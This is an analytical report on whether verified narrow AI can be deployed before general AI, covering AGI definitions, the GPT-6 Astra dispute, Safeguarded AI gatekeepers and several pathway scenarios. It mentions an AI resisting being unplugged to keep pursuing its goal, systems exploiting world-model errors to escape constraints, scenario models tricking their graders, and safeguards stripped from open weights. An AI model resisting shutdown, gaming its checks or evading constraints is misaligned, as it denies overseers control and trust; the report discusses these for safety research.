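# Narrow AI First, General AI Later: The Pathway, Its Forecasting Assumptions and Its Milestones

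## What "narrow", "general" and "verified" mean in this forecast

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one kind of job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or driving a taxi, while a general system does many kinds. Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that equals people across most mental work. In a narrow-first pathway, narrow systems with properties that outsiders can check are in large-scale use before general AI exists. Some researchers and funders propose this order because they expect narrow systems to be easier to make safe. It could also happen unintentionally, if progress towards general AI stalled while narrow systems kept spreading.

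Both versions forecast that verified narrow systems will be in large-scale use before general AI exists. That forecast is neither true nor false until its terms are defined. Someone who counts ChatGPT as general AI will say it failed years ago, while someone who reserves the term for machines that outthink every human expert will say it is still undecided, even if the two agree on every fact about the world. "Narrow" and "verified" are just as ambiguous.

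### Three senses of "narrow"

A system is narrow in training if its developers taught it one domain and it has little skill elsewhere. It is narrow in output if it can produce only one kind of output, which keeps it from expressing any other abilities but doesn't remove them. It is narrow in authority if it may take only certain actions, or none without a person's approval. This blocks only direct action, so a person can still follow a bad recommendation from the system.

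| System | Training | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow: positions of atoms | None: a scientist decides what to do with the result |
| Driverless taxi | Mostly narrow | Narrow: steering, throttle, brakes | Limited to driving, but with no approval of each action |
| Theorem prover | Narrow or general, depending on the model underneath | Narrow: formal proofs | None |
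| General model fine-tuned for medicine | General | Broad: free text | Whatever the hospital allows |
| General model behind a proof checker | General | Narrow: only what passes the check | Set by the rules the checker enforces |

Only the protein-structure predictor is narrow in every column. The taxi can do little besides drive, but on the streets it serves it acts without human approval for each turn, and lives are at stake. It is therefore not "Tool AI", the usual name for capable AI that assists people and does not act on its own. A theorem prover may be less risky, but formal mathematics can express claims about software, power grids and aircraft, so it covers more than "one domain" suggests. The medical model is the weakest candidate for a narrow system. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and a medical chatbot made this way can usually still write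 a computer program if asked.

The model behind a proof checker matters most here because a prominent version of the pathway depends on it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls the checking component a gatekeeper. It lets an AI system act only when someone has shown that the system or its action meets agreed safety rules. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a verifier must certify before every action that a backup controller could still return things to a safe state afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

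Dalrymple's plan begins with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Teams would fine-tune copies of such a model to describe a domain mathematically and to search for proofs, and would adapt another copy into a controller that a checker can verify. The plan would therefore use a general model to produce a verified system for one application. This fits the forecast if "narrow" refers to a system's output or authority, but reverses the forecast's order if it refers to training, because the general model comes first. The forecast can use any of these three senses, as long as the forecaster states which one.

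### Thresholds for "general"

The lowest threshold in use for "general" is the general-purpose model, a single model that handles many kinds of task without new training for each. By this threshold, the forecast order of narrow before general has already failed. General-purpose models have been in mass use for years, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, promises access within days to every Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise user of ChatGPT. ARIA's programme is still working towards its first demonstrations.

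Next up is "weakly general AI", a term from the forecasting site Metaculus, where Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The discussion *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four tasks that a system must complete:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell machine from human;
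- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that calls for knowledge of the world;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Matuschak's notes reproduce a further condition, that the system must be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised sub-systems. Without it, four narrow programs packaged together would count as general. The condition may still be too weak. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, points out that somebody could fine-tune one existing language model on just the listed tasks. The resulting single network would satisfy the wording without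 being general in any interesting way.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick had claimed by February 2026 that various models had together met three of the four conditions, all but the Atari game. The claim is second-hand, and it credits different models with different tasks, which the "unified" clause does not allow. Still, a forecaster who adopts this threshold accepts that a chatbot finishing a 1980s video game might mark the arrival of general AI.

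A much higher threshold is matching professionals in all non-physical work. Most serious definitions of AGI are close to this, but they differ in details that could shift the arrival date by years. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth and autonomy, and a system could have either without the other. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that a system match most experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer. He concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs, where computer work is one task among many. In this forecast, general AI means a system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. That is slightly easier than matching professionals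 in "all non-physical work" and much harder than meeting the Metaculus list.

The highest threshold is superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly everything. If general AI is defined this way, whether narrow or general AI comes first is still open. Even the consultancy Forrester, which holds that AGI is here, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that this AGI is not superintelligence.

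### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A public dispute arose in September 2026 over whether general AI in the stronger, professional sense already exists. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves about Astra (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Business Standard notes that the launch materials made no such formal claim. That weekend Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived; his post dwelt on the Nvidia hardware behind the model (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of both statements by the AGI Society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, found that neither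 man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Their strongest number came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores: 62.7% with a standard software wrapper that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's own reasoning between requests. According to Forrester, earlier frontier models scored around 1%, so either figure is a very large jump. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the environments are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

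Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra falls short of conventional definitions because, although it has improved markedly in areas such as programming, nobody has shown comparable ability in all areas. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was sure an eight-year-old could beat Astra at something trivial. His objection is fair if the definition is "matches all human abilities", but weak if it is "matches skilled people across most cognitive work", since a system could fail a child's puzzle and still do most of an accountant's job.

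Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised a deeper objection, telling Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, confident denials that Astra is AGI are as doubtful as confident claims that it is. Forrester's classification shows how much the answer depends on the definition. It counts Astra as "competent AGI" under criteria it wrote in 2025, but that stage covers software working "within a specific domain under close supervision". As defined above, much of what Forrester calls AGI would be narrow in authority.

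Tests that resemble work are more relevant here than games. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that measures whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Those scores are hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most valuable work, although a low score on a hard test can still be higher than what people would score. On balance, the published evidence suggests that Astra has not reached the forecast's threshold. But it is close enough that a reasonable person could disagree, and on that view it may already be too late for the pathway.

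### What "verified" can mean

Three kinds of assurance come up again and again, and they differ greatly in strength.

Tests are the weakest kind of evidence. If a chatbot refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests that an evaluator gives it, the evaluator still knows rather little about the requests that nobody tried. Dalrymple adds that users can wrap a model in other software and call it repeatedly, which multiplies the situations that no test covered. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same limitation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

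A statistical bound from operation is stronger. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if failures occur independently at exactly that rate, the car still has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing its first million miles without one. To claim the bound with 95% confidence, the operator needs about three million clean miles. The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same, and people may start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them.

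A proof relative to a model is the strongest of the three. For example, a warehouse cart must never hit a stationary obstacle. The model assumes that the cart's brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second squared, that its sensors see every obstacle within 10 metres, and that it brakes without delay. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 8.1 metres at 9 metres per second. Under these assumptions, a controller that caps the speed at 9 metres per second can never cause a collision, and this short calculation covers infinitely many situations. If spilled water reduces the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the cart needs 16.2 metres to stop from that speed, and the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to the warehouse.

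"Never hit a stationary obstacle" is the cart's specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. The assumptions about brakes, sensors and delay form its world model, the mathematical description of the environment in which the safety claim is stated and proved. Some specifications need no world model because they concern only inputs and outputs, for instance that a small change to an image must not change its label. Physical safety always needs one, since harm happens in the world and not in the output. Dalrymple gives a sample specification for an AI controller which, in words, reads:

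P(someone comes to harm under the AI, and would not have done had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

He wants the proof of such a bound to hold for every starting condition in an infinite family, whereas a test can sample only a few.

The proof does not show that the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The specification can also be wrong. For example, the cart might avoid every obstacle but drop its load on someone's foot. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's thesis, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that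 people must audit both carefully.

Narrow systems tend to be easier to verify because their specifications are easier to write. Engineers routinely write specifications for robots and flight controllers, but nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on an open-ended range of facts about the listener and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect that safety can be defined for task-specific systems to suit their context, while general assistants may need a broad definition of harm.

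In this forecast, a property is verified if a proof or a quantitative bound supports it and others can check it. Passing tests is not enough. A taxi company could meet this standard with statistics alone if it opened its complete mileage and crash records to outsiders, so a forecaster who accepts operating records will rate the pathway as more likely than one who insists on proofs.

### Terms for the forecast itself

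A scenario describes one way events could unfold, whether or not its author thinks it likely, while a prediction attaches a probability to an outcome. Dalrymple's account of how a worldwide consensus on gatekeepers might form was a scenario. Ammann's later judgement that a timely consensus has become less likely is closer to a prediction, though it doesn't include a numerical probability.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Metaculus has a similar forecast of how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. A late-2025 copy of Anthony's question page shows a central estimate of 32.8 months, which does not indicate when weakly general AI will arrive.

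A milestone is a dated, publicly checkable event whose occurrence or absence should change the forecast. The prediction-market question *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?* has the right form because it sets a date and counts only quality assurance in an actual industry with actual customers.

A likelihood ratio measures how far a milestone should move the forecast. It is the probability of the observation if the pathway is under way, divided by its probability if it is not. For example, a forecaster might start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and give a milestone a 60% chance of occurring by a set date if the pathway is under way and a 20% chance otherwise. If the milestone occurs, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, and the forecast rises to about 43%. If the date passes without it, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and the forecast falls to about 11%.

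## The proposed pathways and the assumptions they share

Researchers have proposed versions of the narrow-first pathway since at least 2013. The four proposals below differ over which part of an AI system should be narrow, what to verify about it, and what should happen before general AI arrives. In a separate family of scenarios, a similar world comes about by accident because progress toward general AI stalls.

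### Scaffolding: limited systems that help build stronger ones

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), computer scientist Steve Omohundro compares AI development to building a stone arch. An arch is stable only once it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed the form afterwards. Omohundro wants developers to do something similar with a sequence of AI systems, proving each one safe before using it to help build a stronger and less limited successor.

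Omohundro's reason for such caution is that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a system that pursues one rationally will tend to acquire resources and protect itself without being told to. He gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win any while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

The limits on early systems follow from this. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, suggests that developers should be able to prove that an early system

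- runs only on specified hardware;
- uses only specified resources;
- shuts down reliably in specified conditions;
- limits its own self-improvement so that these constraints continue to hold.

None of these restricts what the system knows or which subjects it deals with, so an early system is narrow in authority but not necessarily in anything else. Its training could hardly be narrow, because Omohundro requires it to model human values and forms of government as well as construct the safety proofs for its successors. He admits that formalising human virtues will take much more study, and that positive psychology, the field he has in mind, dates only from 1998.

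Although a proof about a program can be exact, a proof about a physical machine can only bound a probability, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. More seriously, a system whose goal conflicts with its constraints has a reason to look for situations where the mathematical model is wrong. Cryptographers already face this problem. Researchers have shown that one virtual machine could steal a decryption key from another, supposedly separate one by using traces in a part of the processor that both shared. Omohundro therefore wants both an external proof that the constraints hold and a goal that gives the system no reason to break them. The goal alone is not enough, because the system may interpret its terms differently from the people who wrote them.

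Omohundro gives no dates, but he describes a race between safe and harmful systems. Harmful systems have no safety constraints and can use their resources more efficiently, so he concludes that safe systems need more resources to keep up. Dangerous systems would also have to be detected before they gained many resources, which he thinks may require pervasive surveillance. Without it, one developer who skipped the scaffolding could undo the work of everyone who used it. In the journal version of the argument, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), he promises "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development", but this can only apply to the systems that take part.

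A decade later, in *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Developers could then leave the AGI itself inscrutable and instead require it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expect it to become routine as AI gets better at proving theorems and at mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

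In the 2013 version, the limited systems come first and help to build the general one, but in the 2023 version a general system could come first if the guardrails around it are ready. It would be narrow only in what it is allowed to do. The proofs also become harder to state, because "this action is safe" can concern anything the action might affect, while "runs only on this hardware" concerns a single machine.

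### Services: general ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether people need an AGI at all, which neither version of scaffolding addresses. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. Some of these services develop new ones, so in time the collection could cover any task that somebody wants done. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services.

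Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then done with the job. It might translate better if it knew a great deal of psychology, history and geophysics. But optimising it for quality and efficiency will push it to spend all its computation on translating rather than on plans for the future of the world. A service in Drexler's sense can therefore have broad training and still produce only a narrow kind of output.

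Drexler argues that services can get very far without an AGI agent, meaning a single general system that pursues goals of its own. He reasons that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research, and that each improvement will speed up the next. He places this loop in an ordinary development process, where people can inspect the separate steps, rather than inside one agent that rewrites itself, as is usually imagined. Developers build stable systems, use them to build other stable systems, and keep the machinery of development out of the finished product. When he wrote, AI research was automated only in part, in tasks such as searching for better network designs, and people still had to define what to search through.

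Drexler asks for much less than a proof about each service. A stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to long testing before release, and he doesn't think a service needs a formal specification of its task to focus strongly on it. He accepts that the components may stay opaque. Developers would control them from outside, by restricting the information and computing resources that reach each one. Testing doesn't count as verification by this forecast's standard, but proving that some of the outer restrictions hold could. For instance, an outside engineer might be able to prove that a translation service has no network connection without understanding anything about how it translates.

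Drexler's proposal is also partly a prediction that high-level services will exist before AGI agents do. He holds that the agents would then add no value that the services couldn't supply. If he is right, developers would lose little by not building agents. He also thinks AI-based security services could contain later agents, even superintelligent ones. But he concedes that services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower people who mean harm, so someone would still have to prevent or contain both.

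Drexler gives no dates, and his model includes no assumption about how quickly tasks are automated or in what order. The model does make the forecast hard to score, because a forecaster has to decide whether a collection of services that matches skilled people across most cognitive work counts as "a system". The "unified" condition in the Metaculus question would exclude it. If it does count, general AI arrives gradually as services are added, and there may be no clear date before which only narrow systems existed.

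### Safeguarded AI: a general model builds a narrow, proven one

ARIA's programme, unlike Drexler's proposal, requires proofs. Its founding thesis has the most detailed workflow of the four proposals. Dalrymple suggests balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid as one application, and the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. World model. Fine-tuned copies of a frontier model read scientific papers, analyse measurements and question engineers. They propose changes to a mathematical description of the grid, such as how demand varies or how quickly a power station can respond. Human experts audit every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
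2. Specification. Another copy helps the people affected to discuss which risks they will accept, and drafts a numerical requirement. It might state that the probability of a blackout must stay below a certain figure for every starting condition that the world model allows.
3. Training and proof search. A process similar to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, turns a further copy into a controller for the grid. A separate model searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification. If the search turns up a case in which the controller fails, that case can go back into the training data.
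4. Checking. The proof arrives as a certificate, which a simple program can check line by line. Programmers have already verified the checking program itself.
5. Deployment. The controller goes to work only if the checker accepts the certificate and people decide that the benefits exceed the risks. Monitoring software then compares data from the real grid with the assumptions in the proof and raises an alarm when they diverge.

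Dalrymple lists the barrier certificate as one of the many mathematical forms a certificate can take. In its simplest version, it is a function B that assigns a number to each state of the system. B is zero or less at every permitted starting state and greater than zero at every unsafe state, and it never increases as the system runs. A run that starts in a permitted state can therefore never reach an unsafe one. Finding a suitable B for a large grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is usually easier.

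This difference is why Dalrymple would limit the models that converse with people and draft the world model to roughly human level, but let those that search for proofs and control the grid be far more capable. A superhuman model that produces a false proof does little damage, because the checker rejects it. No checker can reject a world model for leaving something out, so human experts have to notice the omission, and they are more likely to do so if the AI that drafted the world model isn't much cleverer than they are.

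In Safeguarded AI, only the finished controller is narrow. The models used to produce it are general, so the plan would probably work badly unless frontier AI improves. The plan requires developers to deploy the capabilities of general models only through verified systems, but it can't require them to wait for narrow systems before training those models.

Dalrymple expected three objections, and ARIA organised the programme around answering them.

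| Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model and specify power grids, epidemics and other systems |
| AI that provably meets such a specification couldn't compete economically | A trained controller for a complex system, in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
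| Even if such AI existed, nobody would use it | An organisation that runs a safeguarded system in real production |

These results would be useful, but Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications limit how far they would generalise. He looks for problems where scientists already understand the phenomenon, can measure it well and can predict it in principle, so that the difficulty lies mainly in the number of components. A power grid fits this description, while psychotherapy and diplomacy don't. Starting with the easier cases makes sense, but success there would be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. A single production system, however well proven, would also be a long way from large-scale use.

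Dalrymple also relaxed the programme's idea of a guarantee fairly early. A slightly later edition of the thesis widened the machine-learning work beyond firm bounds to include estimates that are correct only asymptotically. Such an estimate approaches the right answer as the computation grows, but may have no guaranteed limit on its error when someone has to use it. Under this forecast's definition, a system that relies on such an estimate is verified only if its developers can also bound that error.

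A method for making AI provably follow any specification is dangerous because it would work for a malicious specification too. Dalrymple accepts that the machine-learning part of the programme could make misuse substantially easier. He planned to keep that part secret by default and to publish the modelling language and the proof checker.

In his account of how the plan might change the world, Dalrymple hoped scientists everywhere would come to agree that the approach is feasible, that it could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, that this would take less than 15 years, and that the approach would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Both figures come from a simple game-theoretic model of when rival developers would agree to cooperate. Counted from early 2024, the 15 years would end in early 2039. Until the defences were ready, developers would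 use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

The programme itself was small by comparison. It had £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*, and its final aim was one convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. ARIA changed course in 2025 and now concentrates on open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified artefacts.

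### Tool AI: assistance as a stage on the way

Safeguarded AI would allow an autonomous controller as long as somebody had proved it safe. The Tool AI pathway, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, limits autonomy itself. In its 2025 announcement, the institute describes a future of powerful but controllable systems "designed to assist rather than act autonomously". The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. They would have narrow authority, but their training and output could be broad.

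The scenario looks ahead to 2035, and the Foresight Institute presents it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction or endorsement. The institute also published accompanying forecasting questions on Metaculus. Petrini and Erkers interviewed people from Google, DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities and research organisations, and nearly all of them preferred a Tool AI future "at least for the near term". When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that only one of 39 people in his own survey had voted to ban AI agents, a member of the project replied that the interviewees saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim". They thought it would keep options open by letting society absorb the tools and set up institutions first, then build AGI later from a better position.

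The interviews are decent evidence that Tool AI appeals to people who work on or around AI, but weak evidence that it will happen, since a company that would prefer to wait may still go ahead if its competitors do. The project itself asked Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had contributed to the scenario, to stress-test the scenario in a podcast covering trade-offs, incentives, legal liability, and whether anyone could bring about a Tool AI future.

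Foresight's short definition of Tool AI does not require proof. Control comes from the human who decides what to do with the output, so it is only as good as that person's judgement and attention. It may also be hard to keep the tools from acting on their own. The scenario proposes that national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. Factory robots act without a person approving each movement, so if the scenario includes them, "limited agency" has to mean action within set bounds. Somebody would then have to show that the bounds hold, which means Tool AI would also need something like a gatekeeper.

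### Plateau: narrow because general AI stalls

In all these proposals, somebody chooses the limits. In the Plateau scenario by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, the technology imposes them. It is one of five that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published in July 2025, and it has four premises:

- Developers run out of high-quality data, so extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns.
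- AI agents keep failing at long tasks with many steps.
- Businesses take years to fit AI into complicated work.
- Investors lose interest in ever-larger training facilities.

Narrow systems still do well in this scenario. Accountants use specialised financial agents every day by late 2025, and coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026, but general-purpose agents remain slow and prone to straying from their tasks. Progress slows further in late 2026, while developers compress the best models to run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to local languages and needs.

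Almost nobody in the story's world verifies anything in the sense used here. The software it calls "verifiers" only grades a model's attempts automatically during training, for example by checking a calculus answer or confirming that an online order went through. The models learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks, especially where AI wrote the grader, and every domain needs a new grader. These problems are one reason general agents stall. A controller trained against a formal proof could not cheat as easily, but it could still exploit an error in the world model, which is the weakness Omohundro identified in 2013.

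In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt, using five times as much computing power as any public model has had. The scenario then splits into different paths.

In one ending, the attempt yields only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and investors start to regain confidence only during 2028. Useful tools keep spreading, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary part of life. In the other ending, the attempt succeeds. Within months a rival releases a comparable model and lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. By December 2027 a research group has removed the model's safeguards without making it less capable, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban the open publication of large models only after the hacking has done damage.

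A plateau can provide the time that a chosen pathway needs without anybody using that time. In the second ending, progress is flat for well under a year, and when it resumes there are no gatekeepers and no agreement to hold back. Even in the gentler ending, the safeguards are fairly mundane. Doctors cross-check the AI's diagnoses, and scheduling assistants have hard-coded rules against double-booking.

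The real 2026 looks rather different from the one in Özcan and colleagues' story, in which progress flattens. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time had grown from a few minutes to 12 hours by February 2026, and that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. GPT-6 Astra's large improvement on unfamiliar games in September 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a plateau. None of this rules out a later plateau, but forecasters should not count on the one described for 2026.

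The British report contains comparable cases with later dates. In two of its five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. General AI, as this forecast defines it, has therefore not arrived by then.

Slow Burn is the closer match. In it, shortages of computing power and specialised data, along with the limits of current designs, slow AI progress, and organisations restrict AI's access and autonomy because of legal, social and safety concerns. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict slows progress by disrupting the supply of computing power, and businesses adopt AI more widely, with serious security failures.

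Both scenarios, though, are about general-purpose models rather than specialised systems. The report measures capability by the best of these models, and in both futures they already write nearly all code. Their progress has slowed and people use them with caution, so they are narrow at most in what they are allowed to do. Verification might even suffer, because in Slow Burn the market correction of 2028 leads to investment cuts that constrain safety research. The report adds that slower progress could leave institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough later, much as in the worse ending of Plateau.

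The Government Office for Science attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and deliberately leaves out any new intervention by the British government. The lack of a scenario in which Britain chooses a narrow-first pathway is therefore not evidence that the office thinks that choice is unlikely.

### Five assumptions

The chosen pathways depend, to different degrees, on five claims about the world.

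1. Narrow systems do enough of the valuable work. If they don't, people will want general AI badly enough to build it anyway. "Enough" varies a great deal: Dalrymple asks for a little over 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, while Drexler expects services to cover everything.
2. People can verify the properties that matter. A proof that a system shuts down on command is of little use if the real danger lies in what it does before anybody gives the command.
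3. Verified parts combine safely and lead to safe general AI. A grid controller and a market-trading system might each meet its own specification and still cause a blackout together. And a safe set of narrow systems has to help in some way with the general AI that may follow.
4. There is time. The narrow systems have to be verified and in wide use before general AI arrives.
5. Developers hold general AI back if time is short. This includes developers who took no part in the plan and may gain by ignoring it.

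The table sets out how heavily each pathway relies on them, with Plateau included for contrast.

| Pathway | Narrow systems do enough | Properties can be verified | Parts combine and lead to safe general AI | There is time | Developers hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (Omohundro) | Needed for specific jobs: modelling values and proving successors safe | Essential, by proof | Essential: each system helps build the next | Essential | Essential, with surveillance to catch those who don't |
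| Provably safe AGI (Tegmark and Omohundro) | Hardly needed: the AGI can do the work | Essential, by proof for each action | Essential: guardrails must cover the combined effects of actions | Needed to build the guardrails | Needed until the guardrails are ready |
| AI services (Drexler) | Essential: together they do all of it | Weaker form: testing and outside restrictions | Essential: the collection is the general ability | Services must come before agents | Less needed, if agents add no value |
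| Safeguarded AI (Dalrymple) | Needed, at over 5% of unconstrained AI's value | Essential, by proof or quantitative bound | Needed for the eventual defence against rogue AI | Up to 15 years from 2024 | Essential |
| Tool AI (Petrini and Erkers) | Essential: many of AGI's benefits | Control needed, but not proof | Needed for the later move to AGI | Until about 2035 | Essential |
| Plateau (Özcan and colleagues) | Not needed: nothing better is available | Not needed | Not needed | The stall supplies it, for as long as it lasts | Not needed until the stall ends |

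Plateau needs so few assumptions because it only describes a period in which narrow systems happen to dominate. It becomes a narrow-first pathway in the full sense only if somebody uses that period to verify those systems.

For the chosen pathways, the last two assumptions are closely linked, because the further away general AI is, the less developers have to hold it back. Suppose Safeguarded AI would take the full 15 years. Nobody would have to hold back general AI if it were 30 years away, but if it were three years away, every capable developer would have to wait another 12.

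## Whether specialised systems can do the valuable work

The pathway's first assumption, that narrow systems do enough of the valuable work, depends on both coverage and competitiveness. Coverage is the share of AI's value that lies in tasks a narrow system can do at all. Competitiveness is whether a specialised system does those tasks well or cheaply enough that people don't just use a general model. Narrow systems can have one without the other. A chess program beats every human player but covers almost none of the economy. A set of mediocre office programs might cover every clerical task and still lose customers to a general model that does each one better.

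### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A narrow system does one task, but employers mostly pay for jobs, and most jobs combine many tasks. An insurance claims handler reads a claim, checks it against the policy, looks at photographs of the damage, phones the garage, considers whether the claim might be fraudulent, and writes to the customer. Specialised software could do several of these tasks, but how much it would help depends on which tasks remain.

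Engineers use Amdahl's law for this calculation. If a tool speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose specialised tools do 80% of the claims handler's work instantly. She can then process at most five times as many claims. If preparing inputs for the tools and checking their results takes a tenth of her original hours, each claim takes 30% as long as it did before, and the speed-up falls to about 3.3 times. A general system that could do the whole job would not have this limit.

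A general system could also use what it learned in one task in the next. Someone who notices rust in a photograph of supposedly fresh damage can use that later when deciding whether the claim is fraudulent. A separate image tool would report the rust only if its designers had thought to include it in the output. Developers can chain specialised tools together, as Drexler proposes, but something has to decide which tool to use next and what information to give it. That requires a rough grasp of the entire job, so it will probably be either a person or a fairly general model.

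So far, general models have only part of this advantage. Business Standard reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on multi-step workflows, which leaves plenty for a person to do. But the advantage grows with every improvement in reliability, and a benchmark made of separate tasks won't measure it.

Some jobs consist almost entirely of one task. A taxi driver's job is mostly driving, so a system that only drives can replace nearly all of the paid work. A weather forecast is a finished product, and other people decide what to do about it. Logistics is more mixed. Route-planning software may find a nearly optimal order for a van's deliveries, but somebody still has to load the van and carry the parcels upstairs.

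Drug discovery has a different bottleneck, the time needed for human trials and approval. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. Even instant laboratory work would make the process only 1.5 times as fast. A general AI would face much the same eight years, because patients wouldn't respond to its drugs any sooner, so slow physical steps also limit the extra value of generality. Better drug candidates would bring a bigger gain, since most drugs that enter human trials fail, and a specialised predictor might help find them about as much as a general one.

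The total value of narrow AI is hard to estimate from this evidence. Revenue understates what these systems are worth, because weather services give many forecasts away and scientists download predicted protein structures for free. Adding up the value of everything the systems help produce overstates their worth, because a shipping company that avoids a storm also needed ships, crews and fuel. Researchers who agree about what the systems do can therefore produce enormously different estimates if they count different things.

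### The pressure to let tools act

Even when a narrow tool can handle a task, its owner has reasons to let it do more than advise. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason and a technical one. "Want" in the title is a metaphor for competitive pressure.

The economic reason again comes from Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can become at most twice as fast while the overseer stays. The overseer's share of the delay grows as the AI gets faster. A one-minute approval takes up 10% of the total time when a system needs nine minutes for a decision, but 98% when it needs only a second.

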